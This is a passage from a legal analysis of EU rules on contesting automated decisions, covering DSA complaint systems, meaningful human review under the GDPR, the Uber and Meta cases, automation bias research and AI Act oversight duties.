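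The evidence Privacy First cites does not quite support its conclusion that banks should not be allowed to use automated risk profiling against crime at all. Much of it concerns profiling by public authorities, and discrimination by a bank can come from its staff or policies as well as its software. A ban would also leave every judgment to employees, and there is no published error rate for them or for the software. To compare the two, a bank would have to find out how many people in a sample of those it refused were genuine, but by then they have usually gone to another bank.

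## Complaints against content moderation decisions

Tomasz can contest the closure of his account through the platform's complaints system under Article 20 of the DSA, even if a person made the decision. He doesn't have to show that the closure seriously affected him.

### Who can complain and about what

The DSA's final text, published by the Council of the European Union, opens the complaints system to users and to people or organisations that have reported content. They can complain about any restriction that requires a statement of reasons, from hiding a post to closing an account.

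People who report content can also complain if the platform decides not to act. For example, a cyclist can complain if she reports one of Tomasz's listings as her stolen bicycle and the platform leaves it online. If she reports two listings and the platform removes only one, Husovec points out that both sides can complain at the same time.

Article 20 applies when the platform acted because it considered the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms. A platform might therefore object that the article does not apply when it closes an account over the owner's behaviour, such as a suspicious pattern of logins. Husovec, however, argues that the DSA's rules on content also cover behaviour. Article 20(4) supports this view, because it requires a platform to reverse its decision if the complainant's conduct does not justify the measure.

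In Husovec's reading, a user cannot use the complaint system to challenge a warning label on a post or the disclosure of their identity to someone else. If a platform removes content under an authority's Article 9 order, the user generally has to challenge the order itself. But a platform may remove more than the order required, and the authority cannot reverse that part. Husovec suggests allowing a complaint once the authority has clarified how far its order went.

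### The exemption for small platforms

Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises, which under the EU's general definition have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A platform that outgrows these limits has another 12 months before the duty applies. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, are not exempt even if they employ few people.

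If Tomasz had sold his bicycles through a local cycling forum with six employees, the forum would still have owed him a statement of reasons and due regard for his freedom of expression. It would not have had to run a complaints system, though he could still have gone to court. A small platform can set up such a system voluntarily, but Husovec notes that regulators cannot fine it if the system does not meet the requirements of Article 20.

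The exemption saves small firms considerable expense, but it makes a user's rights depend on the size of the company, which has little to do with how much the user loses when the company closes their account.

### From complaint to reply

Users have at least six months to complain, starting on the day the platform informs them of its decision. If the platform closed Tomasz's account and notified him on 3 December 2026, he has until at least 3 June 2027. If a platform hides someone's posts without telling them, the six months do not begin. Husovec confirms that a user can complain even if no statement of reasons ever arrived, though the user must first notice the restriction.

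Users must be able to complain electronically and free of charge. The complaint system must be easy to use and help people submit precise complaints backed by evidence. Under Recital 58, a platform should not require users to cite legal provisions or make elaborate legal arguments. Tomasz can write that he repainted the frames, and attach his receipts.

The DSA requires the platform to handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" but sets no fixed deadline, whereas a platform worker who contests a suspension must get a reply within two weeks. A month might be reasonable for a complaint about a removed joke, but it is a long time for a trader who cannot reach his customers.

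If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Tomasz can show that the bicycles were not stolen, so his listings did not break the rules. He can also argue that even if one listing did break them, this did not justify closing his whole account. The platform could accept the second argument by removing that listing and restoring the rest of his account.

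A platform can reverse its decision only if it still has the material. Husovec concludes that a platform may disable content at first but must not delete it until the period for complaints has ended. The platform should therefore keep Tomasz's old posts, customer reviews and messages while he can still complain.

The platform must then send Tomasz a reasoned decision and tell him about out-of-court dispute settlement and his other options. In Husovec's view, the platform must at a minimum respond properly to the user's objections. "We have reviewed your account and confirmed our decision" would not meet that standard, because it does not address the receipts. If the platform explained that it rejected the receipts because their serial numbers did not match the frames, Tomasz would at least know what he still had to prove.

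To prevent abuse, a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them. Under Recital 63, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis, so losing several arguable complaints would not be enough to justify a suspension.

### Whether a person must examine each complaint

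Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not take these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about whether a person must examine every complaint, or whether staff may supervise a process in which software decides most of them.

Suppose the platform's software reads Tomasz's complaint, compares it with his listings and rejects it overnight. Qualified employees wrote the instructions, check a sample of results each week and can switch the system off, but none of them has opened his file. The platform has broken Article 20 if the article requires individual review, but may have complied if supervision is enough.

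*A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, defends the supervision reading. It emphasises the word "supervision", which leaves room for staff to oversee the work at a higher level. EU legislators used stricter language in another law two years after the DSA, requiring a human being to make the decision when a platform suspends a worker's account.

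However, the rest of the sentence favours individual review. It refers to the decisions in Article 20(5), which are the replies that individual complainants receive. If software alone rejects Tomasz's complaint, it is hard to call that reply anything but solely automated, however well staff supervise the system. The requirement that decisions not be solely automated would also add little if supervising the whole process were enough to satisfy it. Article 22 GDPR uses similar wording, and the test there is whether a person had a real influence on the particular decision.

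Both sides can also cite Recital 58, under which complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Griffin and Stallman correctly point out that the subject of this phrase is "systems", and they argue that a platform could therefore comply by having people review how the system performs. But the recital begins by stating that users should be able to contest decisions "easily and effectively", and Tomasz could reasonably doubt that a complaint is effective if software similar to that which closed his account also decides the complaint. In any case, a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot remove a condition from it.

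Griffin and Stallman mainly question what human review achieves. They doubt that having a poorly paid worker on another continent glance at a post serves the user's dignity. Overworked reviewers may simply approve what the software recommends, and the DSA barely regulates their pay, training or working conditions. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-qualified team that studies representative samples and corrects the causes of errors.

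Tomasz would benefit directly only if his case happened to be in the sample. Griffin and Stallman allow for this by suggesting that anyone who completely loses access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts.

Husovec writes that humans must oversee the replies, which is compatible with either reading. He agrees, to a limited extent, that the strength of procedural rights should depend on how severe the measure is. The GDPR also gives some support to this view. If an account closure falls under Article 22 and the DSA authorises it, SCHUFA suggests that the DSA must provide human intervention.

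The wording of Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act slightly favours requiring a person to review each complaint. The GDPR strengthens the case for this requirement when a platform closes an account. The case is weakest for minor measures such as hiding a comment, although Article 20(6) does not distinguish between comments and accounts.

### How much work the complaints would take

Griffin and Stallman support their argument with figures from YouTube, which removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, but Article 20(6) applies only to decisions that someone contests.

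According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in about two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

That is an average of about 226,000 complaints a day over 730 days. If a person spent two minutes on each, this would take about 7,500 hours a day. If each reviewer worked seven hours a day, 220 days a year, the platforms would together need about 1,800 full-time reviewers.

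This is more manageable than the total suggests. Griffin and Stallman themselves put the number of Facebook's moderators at 15,000 worldwide. The largest platforms could probably spend two minutes on each complaint, even allowing for managers, training and the need to cover all the EU's languages.

Two minutes may be enough to review a rude comment, but hardly enough to compare Tomasz's receipts with the frame numbers in his photographs. If each review took ten minutes on average, the platforms would need about 8,900 reviewers. More people might also complain if it became easier, and complaints with evidence would take longer to answer. The volume of complaints is therefore a weak argument against a quick look at each one, but a stronger argument against a careful examination. This partly supports Griffin and Stallman, who consider a quick look worthless.

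A platform could reduce the work by letting software accept convincing complaints and send only the rest to staff. If the software could identify exactly the 30% that deserved to succeed, the remaining complaints would take staff about 5,300 hours a day at two minutes each. Users who won would have little reason to object, but accepting a complaint is also a decision under Article 20 and can harm someone else. For example, the cyclist who reported her stolen bicycle would not want software alone to put the listing back online.

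### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

A reversal rate of 30% covers only the decisions that users challenged. People who believe they have been treated unfairly are more likely to complain, so the rate does not show that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong.

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and 50,000 of them are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Users complain about 15,000 of the wrong decisions and 35,000 of the correct ones, and reviewers judge every complaint correctly.

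| | Users complain | Users do not complain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 15,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct decisions | 35,000 | 915,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The platform reverses 15,000 of 50,000 challenged decisions. This 30% reversal rate is six times its error rate of 5%. Another 35,000 wrong decisions stand because nobody contested them.

The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers. If they missed half of the justified complaints, the rate would fall to 15%, even though the original decisions were no better. A platform that rejected every complaint would have a reversal rate of zero. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a low rate alone whether it reflects accurate moderation or poor review.

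A reviewer may reverse a decision that was not an obvious mistake. Tomasz's receipts, for example, might convince a reviewer even if the original suspicion was reasonable given the evidence the software had.

The outcome of a complaint also depends on the standard that reviewers apply. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. The company that wrote the rule therefore usually decides whether the user broke it, and Husovec doubts that a company can be impartial in that position. Even a reviewer who applies the platform's rule faithfully may uphold a decision that an outsider would overturn.

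Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a much lower figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content users produced in a quarter. The rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, although a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

This figure measures something different, because it gives wrongful removals as a share of all content, nearly all of which Meta never acted on. With 200 billion pieces of content, a rate just under 0.1% could mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. The rate does not show what share of Meta's removals were wrong, and it does not cover closed accounts.

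### Meta's appeal forms and its shift to AI moderation

A right to complain is of little use if the complaint form leaves no room for an explanation. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. On 24 October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta did not let users of Facebook and Instagram effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

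EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU's internet transparency rules* (2025) reports that neither platform's appeal system appeared to let users explain why they disagreed or provide supporting evidence. A seller in Tomasz's position could have asked Meta to reconsider but could not have sent his receipts, so a reviewer would have seen much the same information as the software that made the first decision.

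The Commission had worked with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for Meta under the DSA. The Commission also objected to unnecessary steps and confusing design in Meta's handling of reports of illegal content. The findings were provisional, and Meta denied breaking the law, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

In March, while the case was open, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently performed better than its existing methods, and reduce its use of outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that the new tools use large language models and that the vendors, such as Accenture, supply human moderators.

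Better software could prevent some complaints. In Meta's early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But these are Meta's own results for selected problems, and they are little evidence of how well the systems judge a bicycle dealer's receipts.

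Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. That could mean that an employee reads every such appeal, or that employees design the process and look at difficult cases. Meta did not make the same promise for appeals against the removal of a single post.

Meta also introduced an AI assistant that can show users why Meta removed their content and how to appeal. In March, the assistant was only starting to help people who could not log in, and only in selected cases in the United States and Canada. European users with disabled accounts, who probably needed help most, could not yet rely on it.

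### Reports of unexplained suspensions

Users have since described appeals that seemed to have no effect. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports on Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May he found that Meta had suspended the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of a project that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. Both were linked to his Facebook account, which Meta had already taken offline.

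He said Meta's email gave no specific reason. The appeal link took him to a page with a notice that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. If his account is accurate, the form did not meet Article 20(3)'s requirement to help users submit a substantiated complaint.

PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, also lost its Instagram page without being given an explicit reason. Its founder, Ann Austin, bought paid subscriptions from Meta solely for the promised access to human support. She reached a person once, but that person could not help. Meta permanently disabled the account after a few months, and some festivals that had worked with PRAZZLE stopped replying. Several Berlin clubs reported similarly unexplained suspensions in the spring.

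Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the DSA requires. Its public policy is to disable accounts only for persistent violations or serious safety risks. Meta did not answer when she asked whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals, or how an appeal could work if the same automated system decided it.

These reports come from the people affected, and Meta may have had grounds that it did not share with them. The reports also cannot show how common wrongful suspensions are. They still raise a problem under the DSA, which entitles users to reasons and a working complaint form even if the suspension was justified.

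Meta's Oversight Board, an expert body the company set up to review its moderation, has agreed to examine how Meta disables accounts. Meta says this is the first time the Board has done so.

### The commitments of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users who appeal will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files, and people who report illegal content will reach the form in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

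These changes address the Commission's criticism of the appeal form. A seller like Tomasz could explain the repainted frames and prove that he bought the bicycles. The three-file limit could be awkward, because four bicycles would need four receipts and four close-up photographs, but he could combine them into one or two documents if Meta accepts a format that allows this.

A Facebook user who lost an account on 3 December 2026 might have to wait until the end of March for the new form. The six-month period for complaints would still be open then, but a trader who waited could lose a whole winter's sales. If the user appeals before the form is available and fails, Article 20 does not clearly entitle them to a second attempt with evidence.

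The Commission closed this part of the case without a fine. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who defended the outcome by saying that the DSA is meant to change how companies design their services and behave. This is reasonable because a fine alone would not have given anyone a text box, and an appeal against one could have taken years.

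But the commitments cover what users can send and do not specify who reviews it. Meta could have an employee examine the explanation and files, or it could pass them to a language model that drafts the reply. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the organisation Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who checks the evidence and what role automation plays. She also wants the Commission to push for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions, since allowing users to submit evidence does not ensure a faster answer.

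Her organisation documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. The reports show that the concern goes beyond the few cases in the press, but they don't measure how often Meta makes mistakes, because people chose to send them.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the proceedings does not mean it has found Meta compliant with all the relevant rules. It can open a new case, but it currently has none on Meta's complaint procedures. Other parts of its investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

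Meta must comply with Article 20(6) regardless of the commitments. To find out who reads their evidence, users can also check Meta's terms, which must describe its use of human review and its complaints procedure. If the terms are vague, a user whose appeal fails can make an access request under Article 15 GDPR to ask whether software alone rejected the appeal.

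## What makes human review meaningful

If Tomasz asks who rejected his appeal, the platform may answer that an employee did, whether that employee studied his receipts for twenty minutes or clicked "confirm" after three seconds.

The 2018 guidelines on Article 22 GDPR require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements matter just as much when a user asks for human intervention after the decision, since a token review would leave them with no real safeguard.

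The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains the standard in more detail in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft deals with human involvement before the decision, but the authority considers its points relevant to later reviews too. It is a tool for designing a review process, and the authority stresses that it is not a checklist. The authority announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

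### Conditions for the reviewer

A reviewer must be able to overrule the software in practice as well as on paper. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager receives an alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. Staff at Mehret's bank would be just as powerless if they could see that the two faces matched but their screens offered only "refuse" and "request new selfie".

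Reviewers also need to be competent to make the decision without the software, and they need to know roughly how it reaches its results and when it tends to be wrong. Few people are experts in both passports and machine learning, so the authority suggests that specialists work in teams. It cites an Austrian ruling that companies must train and instruct reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) draws a similar conclusion from national cases, that a review does not satisfy Article 22 if staff have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

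The reviewer should consider evidence beyond what the software used. A person may notice that a suspiciously large payment results from a misplaced comma, or that an address is missing because the customer's address is protected. For Tomasz, the relevant evidence includes his receipts and his explanation that he repainted the frames. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets a limit on gathering more evidence, because requests for documents can burden the user and data protection law does not let companies collect more than they need.

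The authority gives no minimum time for a review, since the time needed depends on the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. A daily quota that suits the first task would leave too little time for the second, making that review a formality.

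Staff may have all of this and still be afraid to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could correct the result but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and demanded repayments, employees had targets for the number of debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

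An employer can still check reviewers' work and correct their mistakes. But if it checks only the cases where they overruled the software, reviewers will learn that it is safer to agree.

### The Uber ruling of 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the standard on 4 April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. It said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information. The lower court had relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam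 District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On paper, this process follows much of the guidelines. But the appeal court wanted to know what the employees had done in these drivers' cases, and Uber did not explain how they had influenced the outcome. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which talking to a driver had decided whether to close the account. Uber had therefore not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and the court treated the three decisions as solely automated. Fountain Court Chambers confirms that the appeal ruling overturned the first ruling on human review.

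The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, and the Kraków team may have worked more carefully than the evidence showed. The ruling does not require an interview for every review, but a company that relies on human review should expect to have to prove it. If Mehret's bank told a court that an employee had compared her photographs, it would need a record of what the employee saw and concluded, and preferably of how the employee dealt with anything Mehret had said.

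Meaningful human review can also leave the user without a right to an explanation. The court limited this right, under Article 15(1)(h) GDPR, to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed could not use it to learn how the fraud software worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not solely automated.

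The Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026 on a simpler basis. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's statement on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber disputes part of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The appeal may therefore consider whether anyone reviewed those cases at all before it considers how well they did so.

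### Automation bias and the experiments

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can affect even reviewers who have time, authority and good intentions. It arises partly from the order in which people see information. Someone who first reads "possible fraud" tends to judge everything else in that light. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research in which people were more likely to consider something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score.

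The EDPS describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. Expertise alone therefore does not protect reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion, even in a task they perform every day.

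An explanation can make a reviewer's decision worse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a machine learning system's recommendation and one of several types of explanation. Their choices were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A bank employee who reads "low similarity around the eyes" might likewise find the refusal more convincing without checking anything. Other research that the EDPS cites, published in 2023, found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people are rewarded for getting the answer right. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it makes the answer easier to check.

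A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending decisions made by 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others saw no recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

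This finding weakens the case for human oversight more than the medical experiments do. A reviewer who follows fair and unfair advice equally does not filter out discrimination, and may make a fair system less beneficial by overruling it. If a bank's software rejected dark-skinned applicants more often, having an employee review its decisions would not by itself solve the problem.

There is also evidence that people correct software's mistakes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had fewer moderators and relied more on automation. The European Commission's 2020 impact assessment for the DSA noted that wrongful removals and user appeals increased. This suggests that the missing moderators had been preventing errors, but it was not a controlled experiment, and platforms may have changed their rules or thresholds at the same time.

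None of these experiments tested reviewers of failed identity checks or closed accounts. In the mammogram study, the radiologist and the supposed AI assessed the same image. The person reviewing Tomasz's appeal has receipts that the software didn't have, which should make the software's mistake easier to find. Reviewing only the same four listings would be much closer to the radiologists' task.

### What a high agreement rate means

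An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This high rate could mean that the officers rarely used their own judgment, or that the system was rarely wrong.

In the earlier example of 100,000 bank applicants, the software refused 2,930 people, of whom 1,980 were genuine. If employees reviewed all the refusals and agreed with 95% of them, they would reverse only about 147. Even if every reversal were correct, about 1,833 genuine applicants would still have no account. But if only 5% of the refusals had been wrong, reviewers who made no mistakes would also have agreed with 95% of them.

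To judge its reviewers, a bank therefore needs to know how often each of them is right, not just how often they disagree with the software. Measuring their accuracy requires regular tests with known answers.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which Article 14 calls "automation bias".

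Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together, the two articles put part of the responsibility on the company that designs the software. A bank cannot easily train its staff to question a score if the vendor's screen doesn't let them see how reliable the score is.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification by barring anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

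When these postponed rules take effect, they will cover a bank's AI credit score, but not Mehret's face check or Tomasz's account. Even for the credit score, Article 14 does not require the overseer to hear the person affected, and it sets no minimum time for looking at a case. Awareness of automation bias may also not be enough to overcome it. A loan applicant would still need the GDPR to make sure that somebody considers her side.

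### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Some critics think that a duty to involve people can do harm. A company may release a system that makes too many mistakes, because it can say that employees will catch them. The EDPS warns against treating oversight as a safety net, since the company may then put less effort into testing and improving the software. If something goes wrong, it can blame the employee who clicked "confirm". The researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner discussed this danger at an event the EDPS co-organised in 2024.

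The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is working. The operator also gets the cases that nobody knew how to automate. If the machine is usually right, the reviewer's attention fades, so they may be least alert when it makes a rare mistake.

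The main reply is that many failures of oversight come from conditions the organisation chose and can change, such as the warning in the Polish handbook or the targets in Robodebt. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions, test whether the oversight works and publish the results.

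The critics are right that human review does not justify deploying a poor system. Even if Mehret's bank eventually corrected all 1,980 wrongful refusals, those applicants would have waited for an account, and better software could have spared most of them the wait. But the criticism applies more to employees who approve uncontested results than to those who hear appeals. Better software would not have had access to the receipts in Tomasz's desk drawer. Someone has to consider them, and a law that required only accurate software would give Tomasz no way to make that happen.

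### Designing the reviewer's task

A company can reduce automation bias by hiding the software's result at first. The bank employee would compare Mehret's face with her passport and record a judgment before seeing the similarity score. If the score conflicted with that judgment, the employee would look again. The EDPS reports that clinicians follow this order in some AI-assisted radiology, and that it can help reduce the bias.

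Appeals make meaningful review harder, because the reviewer knows that the software refused everyone in the queue. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. If some files belonged to applicants whom the software had accepted, the reviewer could no longer assume that every file contained a problem. The company should also avoid loaded labels, such as a red risk score, which imply guilt before the reviewer has opened the evidence.

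A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, if the two work independently. If each overlooks 20% of wrongful closures and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. If the second sees the first one's conclusion, or both start from the same fraud score, the benefit may be much smaller. Uber required two employees to agree, but this did not help it in court because the company could not show what either had contributed.

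Disagreement between reviewers is also useful information. In May 2023, Meta's systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another did not. Meta's subject experts then decided that the video could stay up, and its Oversight Board agreed. With a single reviewer, the result could have depended on who reviewed the video. Two full reviews cost about twice as much as one, so a platform might reserve them for account closures.

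Written reasons force a reviewer to connect the evidence with the result, which choosing ready-made phrases from a drop-down menu would not do. If the reviewer writes "Receipts do not match: frame numbers differ on two of four bicycles", Tomasz can answer and a colleague can check the claim. Uber lacked this kind of record. The company should require reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overruling it, since otherwise a tired employee can save time by agreeing.

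Reviewers also need to understand the language of the case. One who cannot read Polish may mistake a repair invoice for proof of purchase, or a joke in a listing for an admission of theft. Machine translation can help with a receipt, but is less dependable for slang and irony. Article 42 DSA requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and linguistic expertise. It does not set a minimum number, so Tomasz could learn how many moderators work in Polish without being entitled to have one review his case.

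Training should include cases in which the software was wrong, because research cited by the EDPS shows that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. Airport security uses a similar method during ordinary work, with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. A platform could add a fictional appeal to its queue, such as one from an invented bicycle shop with convincing receipts. The Dutch authority recommends such tests but warns that monitoring can make staff reluctant to question the algorithm, so it matters how the company explains and uses the results.

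### How much a second AI system can do

The bank could ask a second AI system to recheck the 2,930 refusals before employees see them. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, catching 95% of fraudsters and wrongly refusing 2% of genuine people, and its errors are independent of the first system's. It would clear about 1,940 of the 1,980 genuine applicants, along with 48 of the 950 fraudsters. Employees would then review about 940 cases, which would take about 157 hours at ten minutes each, down from about 490.

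It is optimistic, however, to assume that the two systems err independently. If both perform poorly on dim selfies or were trained on few Eritrean passports, they will tend to refuse the same people. If the second system repeated half of the first one's wrongful refusals, 990 genuine applicants would still be refused. The bank would do better to choose a second system that uses different evidence, such as the passport's chip, than one that runs a similar face comparison.

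A second system can also translate documents, find frame numbers in photographs or draft a reply. The law does not prohibit this kind of preparation, but it leaves certain steps to people:

| Situation | Step for a person |
|---|---|
| A user requests human intervention after a solely automated decision (Article 22(3) GDPR) | Reconsider the decision in light of the user's view |
| A platform decides a complaint (Article 20(6) DSA) | Supervise the process and, on the stricter reading, review the complaint |
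| A bank decides about a customer (Article 76(5) AMLR, from 10 July 2027) | Intervene meaningfully, either in every listed decision or on request |
| A platform suspends or closes a platform worker's account (Article 10(5) Platform Work Directive, through national law) | Make the decision |
| A company acts on a high-risk remote biometric identification (Article 14(5) AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | Verify and confirm the match separately, by at least two people, subject to exceptions |

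A system that prepares a case for human review can easily end up deciding it. If the second system reads Tomasz's receipts and recommends "reject", and the employee nearly always agrees with its recommendations, the decision would still count as solely automated under the EDPB's 2025 draft. It would be safer for the system to list what supports and what contradicts Tomasz's account, with links to the original documents, and leave the conclusion to the employee.

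## Escalating a case from an AI system to a person

A careful reviewer can help Mehret only if her message reaches them. Suppose her bank's app sends customers to an AI assistant before they can reach staff, and she writes, "I tried three times. My passport is real. Why does it not work?"

The assistant may deal with this well. If the app had crashed, the assistant could tell her so at midnight and in Tigrinya, which few Dutch bank employees speak. But it may also mistake her challenge to a refusal for a question about photography and send her tips on lighting. The GDPR prescribes no form for such a challenge, and the bank's one-month deadline runs from the day it receives her request, so the deadline could pass while the bank's records show a solved problem. Or the assistant may interpret her message correctly but have nowhere to send it, so she gets an apology and the same link again.

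Tomasz instead risks missing the deadline to complain. Platforms handle complaints under Article 20 DSA in a separate system, so a chat with the platform's assistant may not count as one. If the assistant keeps replying that "the team is looking into it" and never mentions the complaint form, his six months to file one could run out.

### Article 12 DSA

Article 12 requires every provider of an intermediary service to have a single point of contact where users can reach it directly and rapidly by electronic means. Users must be able to choose the means of communication, "which shall not solely rely on automated tools". The article doesn't exempt small companies, so the cycling forum with six employees still needs such a contact, even though it doesn't need a complaints system.

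The accompanying recital, as published by Hannes Snellman, lists telephone numbers, email addresses, contact forms, chatbots and instant messaging as possible means of contact. Providers should tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and make all reasonable efforts to fund enough staff for timely replies.

A platform may therefore keep its chatbot if it also offers another route, such as an email address that employees answer. It is less clear whether the platform may send everyone through the chatbot first. The word "choose" suggests that users can pick the human route from the start. Husovec treats user-friendly design as a binding principle of the whole moderation process, partly because of Article 12, and argues that providers must justify any obstacle they place before people who report illegal content. By the same reasoning, a platform would have to justify hiding its email address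 behind five chatbot screens.

The contact details must also be public and easy to find, which matters to Tomasz because he cannot log in. But Article 12 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the person who replies to have any power over his account.

### Human intervention in distance financial contracts

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) added Article 16d to the Consumer Rights Directive for consumers who arrange financial services at a distance, for instance through an app. Under Article 16d(3), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a consumer whose trader uses online tools has a right to "request and to obtain human intervention" before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. The trader must provide this intervention in the language of the pre-contractual information. The directive gave member states until 19 December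 2025 to adopt national rules and required them to apply those rules from 19 June 2026.

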